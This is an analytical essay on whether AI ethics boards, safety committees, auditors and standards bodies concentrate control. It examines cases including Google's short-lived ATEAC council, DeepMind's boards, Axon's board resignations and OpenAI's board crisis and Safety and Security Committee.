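# AI Ethics Boards and Safety Review: Do They Concentrate Control?

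## What review bodies do, and what the critique claims

An AI review body is a board, committee, auditor or agency that examines an organisation's work on artificial intelligence and advises or makes decisions about it. Companies set up such bodies to catch harmful products before release and to show customers and governments that someone is checking their work. Governments run their own, or press companies to hire outside reviewers. Critics argue that review tends to strengthen the organisations under review by lending them approval, burdening their rivals and leaving the most capable systems in few hands. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which kind of body they mean and what they think is becoming more concentrated.

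### Who reviews, and what they can stop

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board as a collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. This definition covers bodies with very different powers. Microsoft's AETHER committee advises the company's leadership, while Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram.

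Other bodies do related work. An internal safety committee, staffed by the developer's employees, assesses a model before the company trains it further, uses it or releases it. A committee of the board of directors does the same but sits above management. A trust can hold shares that carry the right to elect directors, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does. External evaluators test models or check a developer's safety controls. A standards body, often funded by its members, writes tests and thresholds for a whole industry. State agencies conduct reviews under a statute or by agreement with developers.

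Who appoints and pays the reviewers, and what the reviewers can stop, are better guides to how much a review body matters than its name, which is a poor one.

| Review body | Who appoints and pays | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory ethics board | The company | Nothing, though members can object in public or resign |
| Internal safety committee | Management | A project or release, for as long as management accepts the ruling |
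| Committee of the board of directors | The directors, from company funds | Whatever the full board will back it in stopping |
| Trust with power to appoint directors | The company at the outset; later, depending on the trust's terms, the trustees | No single release, but it can replace directors |
| External evaluator | Usually the developer | Nothing, unless a law or contract makes its certificate a condition of release |
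| Industry-funded standards body | Member companies | Members' products, as far as the membership rules allow |
| State agency | The government | Anything from nothing to sales in a whole country, depending on the statute |

Most entries in the middle column lead back to the company, but reviewers can be useful without being independent. A committee that management appoints may stop bad projects more often than a panel of unpaid outside critics, which may never stop one.

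According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, six companies that had signed an accord with the Trump administration agreed in December 2026 to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of that month. They also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by 31 January 2027. None of these steps gives a reviewer the power to hold back a model.

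External evaluation raises the question of who pays the evaluators. In one family of proposals, the state sets safety outcomes and licenses private verifiers, which compete to certify developers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that letting developers pick their own auditors creates a conflict of interest. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would risk their own money on each assessment.

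OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, and that their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. An essay in Lawfare explains that FINRA is a federally supervised self-regulatory organisation, which means the industry governs itself under the supervision of a government agency. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a plan to launch the new body without government oversight. If that plan goes ahead, the body will lack the federal supervision that FINRA has.

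State agencies are formally independent of the companies, but some cannot block a release either. Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements. The federal vetting that officials were considering in May 2026 would not necessarily have let them block a release. Hatheway argues that review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

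### Four meanings of centralisation

Centralisation is a shift of something towards fewer people or organisations, and critics of review bodies use the word for at least four somethings:

- Control within a company. A chief executive takes over release decisions that five product teams used to make, by way of a safety committee whose members she appoints.
- Market share. A small developer cannot afford a mandatory test and closes, and its customers move to the largest firm.
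- Access to capability. A developer's staff can use the full version of a model, while everyone else gets a restricted service or nothing.
- Political power. A few executives and officials settle the rules for AI in private meetings, and voters have no way to remove them or overrule them.

Austin (2026) makes the last of these complaints in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, saying that such decisions now happen without political accountability. The complaint applies to governments as much as to firms. In one analysis, the Cato Institute objects that the White House vets frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) ad hoc, without published reasons or opportunities for appeal, so officials could abuse the process.

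A single decision can push these four in different directions, so whether a review body "centralised power" depends on which kind is meant. Suppose that Alder, an invented company, has built a model that finds flaws in software. Its chief executive used to decide on releases alone. Now a panel of seven outsiders has a binding veto, and it blocks the public release because criminals could use the model too. Control within Alder has become less concentrated, since the chief executive no longer decides alone. Access to the capability is more concentrated than it would have been after a release, since only Alder's engineers can run the model. Alder's market share could rise or fall, because the company has one product fewer to sell but can use the model to improve all its others.

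People who propose oversight have sometimes distinguished these risks better than its critics have. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft among others, proposed safety standards for frontier models, with licensing as one option for enforcing them. It treated centralisation of power among licensed companies, abuse of power by governments, and regulatory capture as separate risks. It called for authorities able to intervene against abuses of market dominance, and government support for wide access to low-risk systems, to counter centralisation. It also called for checks and balances on the regulator to prevent government abuse, and institutions that limit private influence to prevent capture.

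None of this settles whether a given shift in control is bad. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of catastrophic risks, argues that neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion is automatically safe, because the first can give a few organisations disproportionate authority and the second can make dangerous capabilities hard to monitor.

### The six premises

Critics usually make the case in pieces. Assembled, it has six premises:

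1. A board that an organisation creates to review itself can lend approval without checking anything.
2. Internal review moves decisions to whoever controls the reviewers.
3. The organisations under review shape the standards that reviewers apply.
4. Even honest review costs entrants more, relative to their means, than it costs incumbents.
5. When reviewers refuse to release a model, the capability stays with its developer.
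6. Joint review gives leading firms a reason to coordinate with one another.

The conclusion is that review bodies systematically favour concentrated control.

Each of these claims supports the conclusion independently, so refuting one does not refute the others. They also concern different kinds of centralisation. The claim about who controls the reviewers concerns power within a company, the claim about costs concerns market share, and the claim about refusals concerns access. Reforming appointments to make reviewers more independent should weaken the worries about empty approval, internal control and self-written standards. It would do much less about costs and refusals, because both effects would occur even with a perfectly honest reviewer.

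Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, gives the fullest single statement of the critique in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to the white paper on frontier regulation. He argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as no computer maker can guarantee it of a computer. A regulator that insists on safe models will therefore, in his view, end up restricting the public to a narrow service while people inside the developer keep the full model. Those insiders can study and modify the model and use it to build better ones, so their lead grows. Howard also argues that licensing forces any entrant to ask permission before building a model that matches the state of the art, and that every interest group will compete to influence who sits on the licensing board.

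Howard's argument starts with access to capability, moves to market share and ends with political power. Each step is an empirical claim that could be false even if the others are true. He opposes licensing the development of models, not review in general. He favours disclosure rules and wants safety checks and audits before anyone connects AI to certain kinds of sensitive infrastructure.

### Capture and entrenchment

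Two processes can produce the outcome critics fear. Capture occurs when a reviewer comes to serve the interests of those it reviews. Entrenchment is any effect that makes an incumbent harder to displace, whatever the reviewer's loyalties.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard Business School define capture strictly. Under their definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, an industry must, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turn regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Other writers define it more broadly. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that capture often works without corruption, through the industry's greater expertise, staff who move between regulator and firm, and power over the agenda.

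Safety review can entrench incumbents even when the reviewer has not been captured. If an incorruptible examiner charges every developer $5 million for a safety test, a firm with revenue of $10 billion pays 0.05% of it, while a firm with revenue of $10 million pays half. Capture can also occur without entrenchment, since a captured reviewer who approves every product helps entrants as well as incumbents.

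These problems need different remedies. A new appointments process might prevent capture but would not change the $5 million fee. An exemption for small developers would partly help with the fee. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed exempting non-frontier models developed by start-ups and universities, and Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* replies that this protects a start-up only until it succeeds.

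Motives are a weak guide to either process. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says he thinks many of the industry's safety views are sincere. He adds that commercial considerations matter too, because cheaper rivals threaten the companies that hold those views.

### Three readings of "systematically"

For a given meaning of centralisation, let Δ be the level of concentration with a review body minus the level in the same circumstances without it. AI development also concentrates for other reasons, and Howard himself lists Google's data, chips and data centres. The presence of review bodies in a concentrated market is therefore not by itself evidence that the bodies increased concentration.

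On the strongest reading of the critique, Δ is positive for *every* review body. One well-documented counterexample would refute this, and few scholars of regulation would defend it. Moss and Carpenter write that there is no longer compelling evidence for the old view that powerful incumbents inevitably buy or sway their regulators. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends independent oversight bodies with subpoena power as checks on concentrated power. Since this is a proposal, it shows only that a counterexample is conceivable.

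A weaker reading is that Δ is positive *on average*. The economist George Stigler's claim that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" has this form. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes it and adds that this does not make all regulation futile or malign. Testing this reading would take a sample of bodies not chosen for their notoriety, a credible estimate of what would have happened without each, and some way to weigh a national regulator against a company panel that meets twice a year. Carpenter, writing for ProMarket, says there are no agreed measures or warning signs for identifying capture, and Carpenter and Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, report that observers often misdiagnose it.

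The remaining reading is that Δ is positive *by default*, unless someone designs the body otherwise. If so, concentration should rise around bodies that organisations designed for themselves, and rise less, or fall, around bodies with a particular safeguard, such as outside funding or a binding veto. There should also be a reason why organisations choose the weaker design when left alone. A plausible one is that a strong reviewer limits management's freedom. The claim is testable only if its defenders name the safeguards before anyone looks at the results. Otherwise, they can dismiss any counterexample as a body that someone "designed otherwise".

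### How a board can do nothing and still entrench power

Critics often say that review bodies are ineffective, and they also often say that these bodies entrench the powerful. The two complaints seem incompatible, because a body that has no effect should not be able to entrench anyone.

The complaint that review bodies are toothless is about their effect on the conduct under review. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, warns that where nobody has the authority to say no, review "safety-washes" decisions that officials made for other reasons. The entrenchment complaint is instead about how review affects the customers, regulators and rivals who see that it took place.

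An advisory board could increase its sponsor's market share without ever changing the sponsor's products or conduct. The sponsor might mention the board in every bid for hospital contracts, and after a few years hospitals might require all bidders to have one. A ten-person rival that could not recruit professors for its own board would then stop bidding. A licensing board could have a similar effect if it waved through the firms that helped write its exam but applied the exam in full to newcomers.

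An idle board can make a company's conduct worse. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board's work, which would be a particular problem if the board can check only superficially.

The two complaints are only partly compatible. A board's approval strengthens a company only if someone outside the company relies on it. If hospitals, legislators and journalists all regard the board as decoration, its approval will not win the company any contracts. A critic who makes both complaints about one board must therefore show that the company's conduct stayed the same and that some customer, investor or regulator acted differently because the board existed.

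## Advisory boards that lend approval without power

Critics describe how an advisory board can lend a company approval without restraining it. The company gets into trouble over something it has built or sold, then announces a board of respected outsiders. Press coverage shifts from the product to the board's members, and legislators, staff and customers who were demanding binding limits wait to see what the board recommends. The board meets a few times a year and gives advice, but management still makes every decision it made before.

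A board's terms usually reveal whether it has a veto. It is harder to tell whether anyone stopped asking for stronger oversight because the board existed.

### Ethics in place of regulation

The usual name for this is ethics washing. Wagner (2018) made an early version of the argument in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, criticizing governments as much as companies. He argues that governments that cannot or will not regulate a technology turn to ethics as the easier option, and "ethics" becomes a new name for industry self-regulation. A framework meant to go further than the law can then become an excuse for ignoring it.

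Wagner's corporate example is DeepMind, the AI laboratory Google bought in 2014. On a conference panel, a member of its ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved. By Wagner's account, she blamed the British government for a scandal involving DeepMind, in which 1.6 million people's health data was shared without a legal basis.

Wagner's government example is the European Commission, which announced in 2018 that it would base draft AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asks why the Commission didn't simply call for those rights to be implemented. In a voluntary guideline they become what he calls potential rights, because nobody can go to court over them. The Commission threatened stricter rules without saying what would trigger them, and Wagner thought it would probably act only after frequent and well-publicised violations.

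He doesn't reject ethical frameworks altogether, and he sets six minimum conditions for taking one seriously:

- early and regular involvement of the people with a stake in the technology
- a mechanism for independent oversight from outside
- openness about why decisions came out as they did
- a stable list of values, with a plausible justification for choosing them
- no substitution of ethics for fundamental or human rights
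- a clear statement of how the commitments relate to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict

An independent board would meet only one of these criteria. A company could appoint impeccable outsiders and still fail Wagner's test if it cited the board as a reason not to legislate.

Wagner shows people talking about ethics when they could have been talking about law, but he does not try to measure how much regulation there would have been otherwise. Critics can also easily take the charge too far, and Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns them against dismissing ethics itself because companies have misused the word. For *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, Taylor and Dencik (2020) interviewed people in industry, activists and scholars and found considerable variation in how firms use ethics, so whether the charge holds depends on the particular board.

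### Google's nine-day council

Thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, under which the company supplied the US Air Force with AI for analysing drone imagery. Google responded in June 2018 with a set of AI principles. On 26 March 2019, its head of global affairs announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), an outside body to advise on applying the principles.

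*An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced eight members. They included the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the former diplomat William Burns. Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, were also members. The council was to meet four times during 2019, and Google planned to publish a report summarising the discussions.

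Google was open about how little power the outside council had. Walker said at the launch that it could not veto projects, though its reports "will help keep us honest", according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019). Google already had an internal process for hard cases, with a council of senior executives as the final stage, as 9to5Google (2019) reported. The outside council would supplement that process, but the executives would still make the decisions.

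The critics' story fits well up to this point, but then the pressure on Google grew. Acquisti withdrew on 30 March, saying this was not the right forum for him. By the evening of 1 April, 855 Google employees and 143 other people had signed a letter against James's appointment, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). Nearly 2,500 employees eventually signed. Google scrapped the council on 4 April, before it had held a meeting. It had lasted barely more than a week, according to Piper's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019).

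The council may have collapsed partly because Google wanted approval from audiences that disagreed with one another. BloombergQuint's *Google AI Ethics Council Is Falling Apart After a Week* described the council as a way to appease critics while the company pursued lucrative cloud contracts. MIT Technology Review suggested that Google may have appointed James and Gibbens to please its right-wing critics, since its chief executive was meeting President Trump at about the same time. If both accounts are right, the members who reassured right-wing critics angered the other critics Google was trying to appease.

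The council is therefore only a partial example of the first premise. Its terms gave it as little power as critics say such boards have, but it never lent Google much approval because the company's staff refused to accept it. Several experts in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* found the staff's role more interesting than the council. Os Keyes, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, concluded that direct organising works. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University said that nobody serves on an ethics board as their main job, and that at worst these boards provide cover.

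Management suffered only some embarrassment. After 4 April, the same executives made the same decisions, and Google promised to find other ways to get outside opinions.

### The board DeepMind was promised

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million and agreed, as part of the deal, to set up an ethics and safety board. The fullest account of what followed is The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, from January 2017. The public had learned of the board only through a leak. Three years after the deal, DeepMind still refused to say who was on the board or what it discussed, and wouldn't officially confirm that it had met.

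Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, gave the only on-the-record answer about the ethics board at a press conference in January 2016. He said that the company had convened the board, that it was internal and confidential, and that its purpose for now was to educate its own members. A spokesperson later added that outside experts needed a lot of time to get up to speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the board's silence, saying that a board concerned with long-term issues should be done well rather than quickly.

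The DeepMind board doesn't fit the critics' story well, because there was no scandal to calm and a board with a secret membership could do little to reassure the public. It may have reassured the sellers, though. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told The Guardian that Google's offer was not, to the best of his knowledge, the highest, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral board to oversee the lab's future work. If Tallinn is right, the promise helped one of the largest technology companies acquire one of the most capable AI laboratories, and three years later no outsider could tell whether Google had kept it. But Tallinn had not seen the negotiations, and the alternative was a different buyer, so it's unclear how much less concentrated the industry would have been without the promise.

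DeepMind also had a second board, for its health projects, which was more open than the first in most respects. Its members, including the editor of *The Lancet*, first met in June 2016 and were to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, presented the fact that they had no pay or contracts as proof of their independence. In April 2019, the same month ATEAC ended, Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* relayed a report that Google was dissolving this panel too, which the panel's openness had given it no power to prevent.

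The review body that DeepMind eventually described in detail was internal. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) explains that an Institutional Review Committee met every two weeks to evaluate the company's projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members included machine-learning researchers, ethicists, safety experts, engineers, security specialists and policy staff.

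Their worked example is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. DeepMind was cautious at first because people might use such predictions to cause harm. It consulted more than 30 outside specialists in fields such as biosecurity, bioethics and human rights, and concluded that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to do harm with proteins, since many practical barriers would remain. Many of the specialists also argued strongly for free and widespread access. The committee then endorsed publishing the code and a free public database, which held over 200 million predicted structures by September 2022.

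Here a company's own review body endorsed spreading a capability widely, which counts against the view that review always keeps capabilities in few hands. It is weaker evidence that the committee had power, because the account is DeepMind's own and nothing in it suggests that management wanted a narrower release. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues say that reviewers regularly suggest research to change or slow down, but name no project that the committee stopped. Belias (2024), in *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI*, reports that by 2024 a Responsibility and Safety Council was evaluating Google DeepMind's research, projects and collaborations.

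### Axon's board and the armed drones

Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for police, set up an AI ethics board of outside specialists in law, policing and technology. The board could only advise, but for some years the company appeared to listen. In 2019 the board recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to.

In spring 2022 Axon's ethics board voted eight to four against a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. In May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, responded by announcing a plan to develop Taser-armed drones for schools, which the company had not first discussed with the board. In early June nine members, most of the board, resigned together and publicly explained why. Axon announced at almost the same time that it was pausing the project.

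### Telling a symbolic office from one with power

All three companies could say that they had taken ethical advice, so having a board doesn't show that a company is serious about ethics. *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) is the most careful attempt to distinguish the serious cases from the rest. It defines ethics washing as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting in ways that sufficiently match the signal. The definition leaves out intentions because outsiders cannot observe them. A common form of ethics washing is the symbolic ethics office, which advertises itself as promoting ethical values but has no effect on what the organisation does, though its members may be sincere and their advice may be good.

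An office escapes this description, on their account, if and only if it has organisational power. They take their theory of power from a 1971 paper by David Hickson and colleagues on why some departments get their way. A unit needs all three of the following, each at least to some degree:

- It copes with uncertainty that affects the rest of the organisation. For an ethics office, this could mean influencing release decisions whose consequences nobody can predict well.
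- It is hard to replace, for instance because it combines ethical and technical expertise that the organisation can't easily get elsewhere.
- It is central. Its work connects with that of other units, and if it stopped, the organisation's main work would quickly and substantially suffer.

Roughly, imagine that the office vanished overnight and ask who in the company would notice. Biddle and colleagues apply this to ATEAC, and it does badly. Its members were unpaid outsiders due to meet four times a year, and Google's engineers would have been free to ignore them. It probably would not have been missed even if it had lasted longer. (They treat the lack of pay as one sign of weakness, whereas Suleyman had offered it as a sign of independence. Both can be true of the same panel.)

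They also suggest that investigators ask whether projects must get the office's approval, whether it has ever refused a project, and whether other units follow its rulings consistently. They argue that a company that advertises an ethics office takes on an obligation to answer such questions in good faith, and that a failure to answer is a reason to suspect washing, though other evidence could outweigh it.

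DeepMind's 2014 board does poorly by this standard. Senior people at the company cited it as one way they were trying to lead on ethics, but the company declined to tell a newspaper who was on it. Bostrom's defence might have outweighed the suspicion in the first year, but it is harder to accept in the third. The Institutional Review Committee does much better on centrality, since it examined live projects every two weeks. Whether work would have stopped without it depends on whether projects needed its approval, which is unclear from DeepMind's description.

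Axon is the hardest to classify. The company followed its board on face recognition but bypassed it on drones. This resembles what Biddle and colleagues call the selectively committed office, whose organisation follows its principles except when they become too inconvenient. But such an office has real power most of the time, and it isn't obvious that Axon's board ever did. Perhaps in 2019 the board merely agreed with what the company was already inclined to do.

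Biddle and colleagues' test may be too strict. The specialists whom DeepMind consulted on AlphaFold held no office and could have left without disrupting anything. Yet when DeepMind considered leaving out the system's low-confidence predictions, they persuaded it to keep them, clearly labelled. Biddle and colleagues allow that a powerless office might do some good, but they class it as merely performative. This makes little difference to the question of who holds control, because management keeps control as long as it is free to ignore the advice, even when the advice is excellent.

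Biddle and colleagues suggest that an ethics office's power would come from market or public pressure, government pressure, and demands from people the organisation needs to keep, such as major investors or scarce engineers. The office becomes indispensable when it helps the company cope with these. This creates a problem for the critics' account, in which the board's function is to make the pressure go away. A board that succeeded at that would remove the reason for people inside the company to listen to it, so it might well be most influential in its first year.

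### When a powerless board concentrates anything

A powerless board increases concentration only if its approval attracts customers, as in the earlier hospital example, or if it replaces a stronger check.

A little notation helps. Let *p* be the probability that a binding check arrives if there is no board, *q* the probability if there is one, and *c* the amount by which that check would reduce concentration, on whatever scale one cares about. By this route, the expected value of Δ is

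Δ = (*p* − *q*) × *c*.

If a board cuts the chance of a strict audit law from 30% to 20%, and the law would have lowered concentration by 10 points, the board raises expected concentration by one point. If the board changes nobody's mind, the law is just as likely as before and expected concentration stays the same. A board that collapses in public might even make binding rules more likely, which would lower expected concentration.

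The sign of *c* also matters, and critics often assume it. Many of them also believe that binding safety rules favour large firms. If so, *c* would be negative for market share, and a board that prevented such rules would be protecting entrants. Critics who claim both that sham boards entrench incumbents by preventing regulation and that regulation entrenches incumbents therefore need to specify which regulation they mean in each case. The first claim is most plausible for rules that limit what a dominant company may do, such as data-protection law, and the second for rules that add to the cost of entering the market.

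A legislator citing an advisory board as a reason to drop a bill would be good evidence that the board displaced stronger oversight. So would a draft law losing its audit requirement soon after a company announced its board, or a company closing a stronger internal committee and pointing to its new outside advisers. Comparing similar companies or countries with and without boards, to see where binding rules arrived later, would provide better evidence.

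None of the three cases supplies this. Google's council created more pressure than it relieved, at least from staff. Axon's board did not prevent a public controversy over the drone plan. DeepMind comes closest, because Tallinn describes a seller accepting a promised board as part of a bargain. DeepMind's owners might have demanded something else instead, such as a contractual veto over military uses, but that is guesswork.

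Wagner's European example now supports his argument less well. The EU went on to pass the AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and requires assessments of high-risk systems before they reach the market. The voluntary guidelines did not prevent binding law, but the sequence of events doesn't show whether they delayed it, weakened it, or made it easier to pass by getting officials used to the idea that AI needed rules.

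Displacement seems possible, but the case for it so far seems to rest on plausibility. The first premise would need to be much stronger to support a claim about centralisation. It holds up better as a claim that boards provide approval without scrutiny, because Google designed ATEAC in a way that made scrutiny without consequences the likely outcome.

### Whether resigning is a kind of power

Defenders of advisory boards reply that members can constrain a company without a veto, by objecting in public or resigning. Companies recruit respected people for their reputations, and the better those reputations are, the more damage the members can do by resigning together. On this view, a board without formal powers still influences management, because a sensible chief executive will avoid provoking its members.

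Axon is the best available test of the reply, but the evidence is inconclusive. Nine board members resigned, and the company put on hold a weapon for use in schools that it had just announced. But the plan had also drawn heavy criticism from people outside the board, and the pause and the resignations came too close together to separate their effects. It is quite possible that Axon would have paused anyway. Knowing that its advisers were about to leave probably made the decision easier, though it's hard to say by how much.

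Only weeks before the resignations, the board had voted against a much smaller version of the idea. The possibility that members would resign did not stop the chief executive from announcing the larger one. Either he didn't expect them to leave or he thought the announcement was worth it. The threat of resignation therefore failed as a deterrent in the one case that outsiders could observe. It may have worked at other times, since the public wouldn't hear about a project that management dropped to avoid a dispute.

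The threat of resignation also depends on conditions that the company controls. The public has to know who the members are, and the members have to be free to say why they left. The public would not have noticed a resignation from DeepMind's 2014 board, because nobody outside knew who was on it. The members also have to find out about the project in time. Axon announced its plan publicly, but a company that kept the same drone secret could have developed it for years without its advisers knowing they had a reason to resign.

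Even under good conditions, resigning mostly just makes one decision harder for a company. After nine members left Axon's board, the company still had the authority to restart the drone project, and fewer people inside it were likely to object. A board with a veto can refuse a project each time the company proposes it. Axon's former members could still criticise the company later, but only from outside, like everyone else.

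## Who controls safety review inside a company

Google's council and Axon's board could not refuse anything. The critique's second premise is that even if reviewers can refuse, that power will in practice belong to whoever appoints them, pays them or writes the rules they apply. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each created bodies with formal power, so the histories of these bodies test the premise better than those of the advisory boards do.

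### Google's review of "sensitive topics"

In 2020 Google added a stage to its pre-publication review of its scientists' papers. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) described the change, drawing on internal documents and interviews with researchers. Google asked scientists to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain subjects, such as face analysis or the sorting of people by race, gender or political affiliation. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020) lists more of them, including the oil industry, China, self-driving vehicles, recommendation systems and bias in Google's own services.

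Google declined to comment on the story, but the Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin quote an internal page on which it justified its review by warning staff that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. This is a reasonable concern, since a plaintiff could quote a company's study of its own product in court. But in at least three cases Google also asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One senior manager told researchers who had written a paper on content recommendation to take great care to "strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges.

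The story came out three weeks after Google parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team. Gebru had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. It discussed the energy used to train them, the biases they pick up from web text, and how easily readers mistake fluent output for understanding. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She asked who had reviewed it and what they had objected to, and said that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said Google had fired her, and TechRadar's *Google tells its scientists to be more positive about AI* mentions the criticism Google received over her departure.

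Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the authors had submitted the paper a day before its deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks, and had overlooked work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's colleagues replied that reviewers had often approved papers on short notice. Margaret Mitchell, who led the team with Gebru, said that blocking papers for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research would amount to censorship. Reporters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through the sensitive-topics process or some other review.

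Critics call this control over researchers because the reviewers were lawyers and public relations staff, whose job is to protect the company. The work they judged was valuable partly because it told the company things it did not want to hear. Researchers could not appeal to anyone outside management. If a company employs an ethics team to learn about problems early, it defeats much of that purpose by giving the team's critics inside the company a say over the findings.

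It is harder to say how much research the process changed. Dean said that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, and the known interventions are few by comparison, but nobody can count the papers that scientists toned down in advance or never started. Google could not suppress Gebru's paper, because some of her co-authors worked elsewhere and published it in March 2021. The company controlled only which of its own employees could put their names to it. Even so, decisions that scientists used to make among themselves moved to officials who answered to management, as the second premise predicts.

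### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On paper, few corporate boards have been as independent of management and investors as OpenAI's was in 2023. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015, and the nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit subsidiary it later created to raise money. The directors' duty was to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people across most work) benefits all of humanity. Microsoft had invested a reported $13 billion but had no board seat. A majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive, and no investor had a legal right to reverse the decision.

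On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave almost no details. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he then quit the company. Microsoft offered jobs to both men and to any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal. By the night of 21 November, Altman had an agreement to return. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board, and he regained his own seat the following March.

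Nobody challenged the board in court. It controlled the company, but the company's value lay in its staff, who could leave, and in computing power that Microsoft supplied. The staff also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of their shares to investors at a reported company valuation of $86 billion. The board probably made things worse by not explaining its reasons, since it was asking staff to give up a popular leader and perhaps a fortune. Biddle and colleagues ask who would be hard to replace. Here it was the staff, since OpenAI replaced three directors in a few days but could not have replaced 700 engineers and researchers in a year.

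People disagree about whether Altman's dismissal was a safety decision. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded that it came from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the two explanations are hard to separate, because a board can't oversee safety without information it can trust.

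Either way, the episode counts against the second premise. Neither Altman nor Microsoft appointed the directors, so if control went to whoever picks the reviewers, the board should have won. Management won because the company could not run without it, and a better appointments process would not have changed that.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left that September, when the committee became an independent oversight committee of the board with authority to delay launches, as Peters reported for The Verge. Its members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs it. Management briefs the committee on safety evaluations before major releases.

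The committee's powers became part of a legal bargain in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the change and obtained undertakings in exchange for not opposing it. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) contains the following terms:

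- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions.
- It can require safeguards or halt a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings.

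The nonprofit also keeps the sole right to appoint the company's directors. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. If so, they mainly gave an outside party standing to complain. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without California's consent, and disputes go to a San Francisco court. OpenAI promised to preserve the committee's power to halt releases, but it promised only to give notice of other material changes to the committee's authority.

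The weak point of the committee that reviews OpenAI's releases is its membership. In September 2026, lawyers from two advocacy groups checked OpenAI's compliance for the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) and found that Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. Everyone else on the committee therefore also helps to run the company. A director could approve a launch schedule and then have to decide whether the model was safe enough to meet it.

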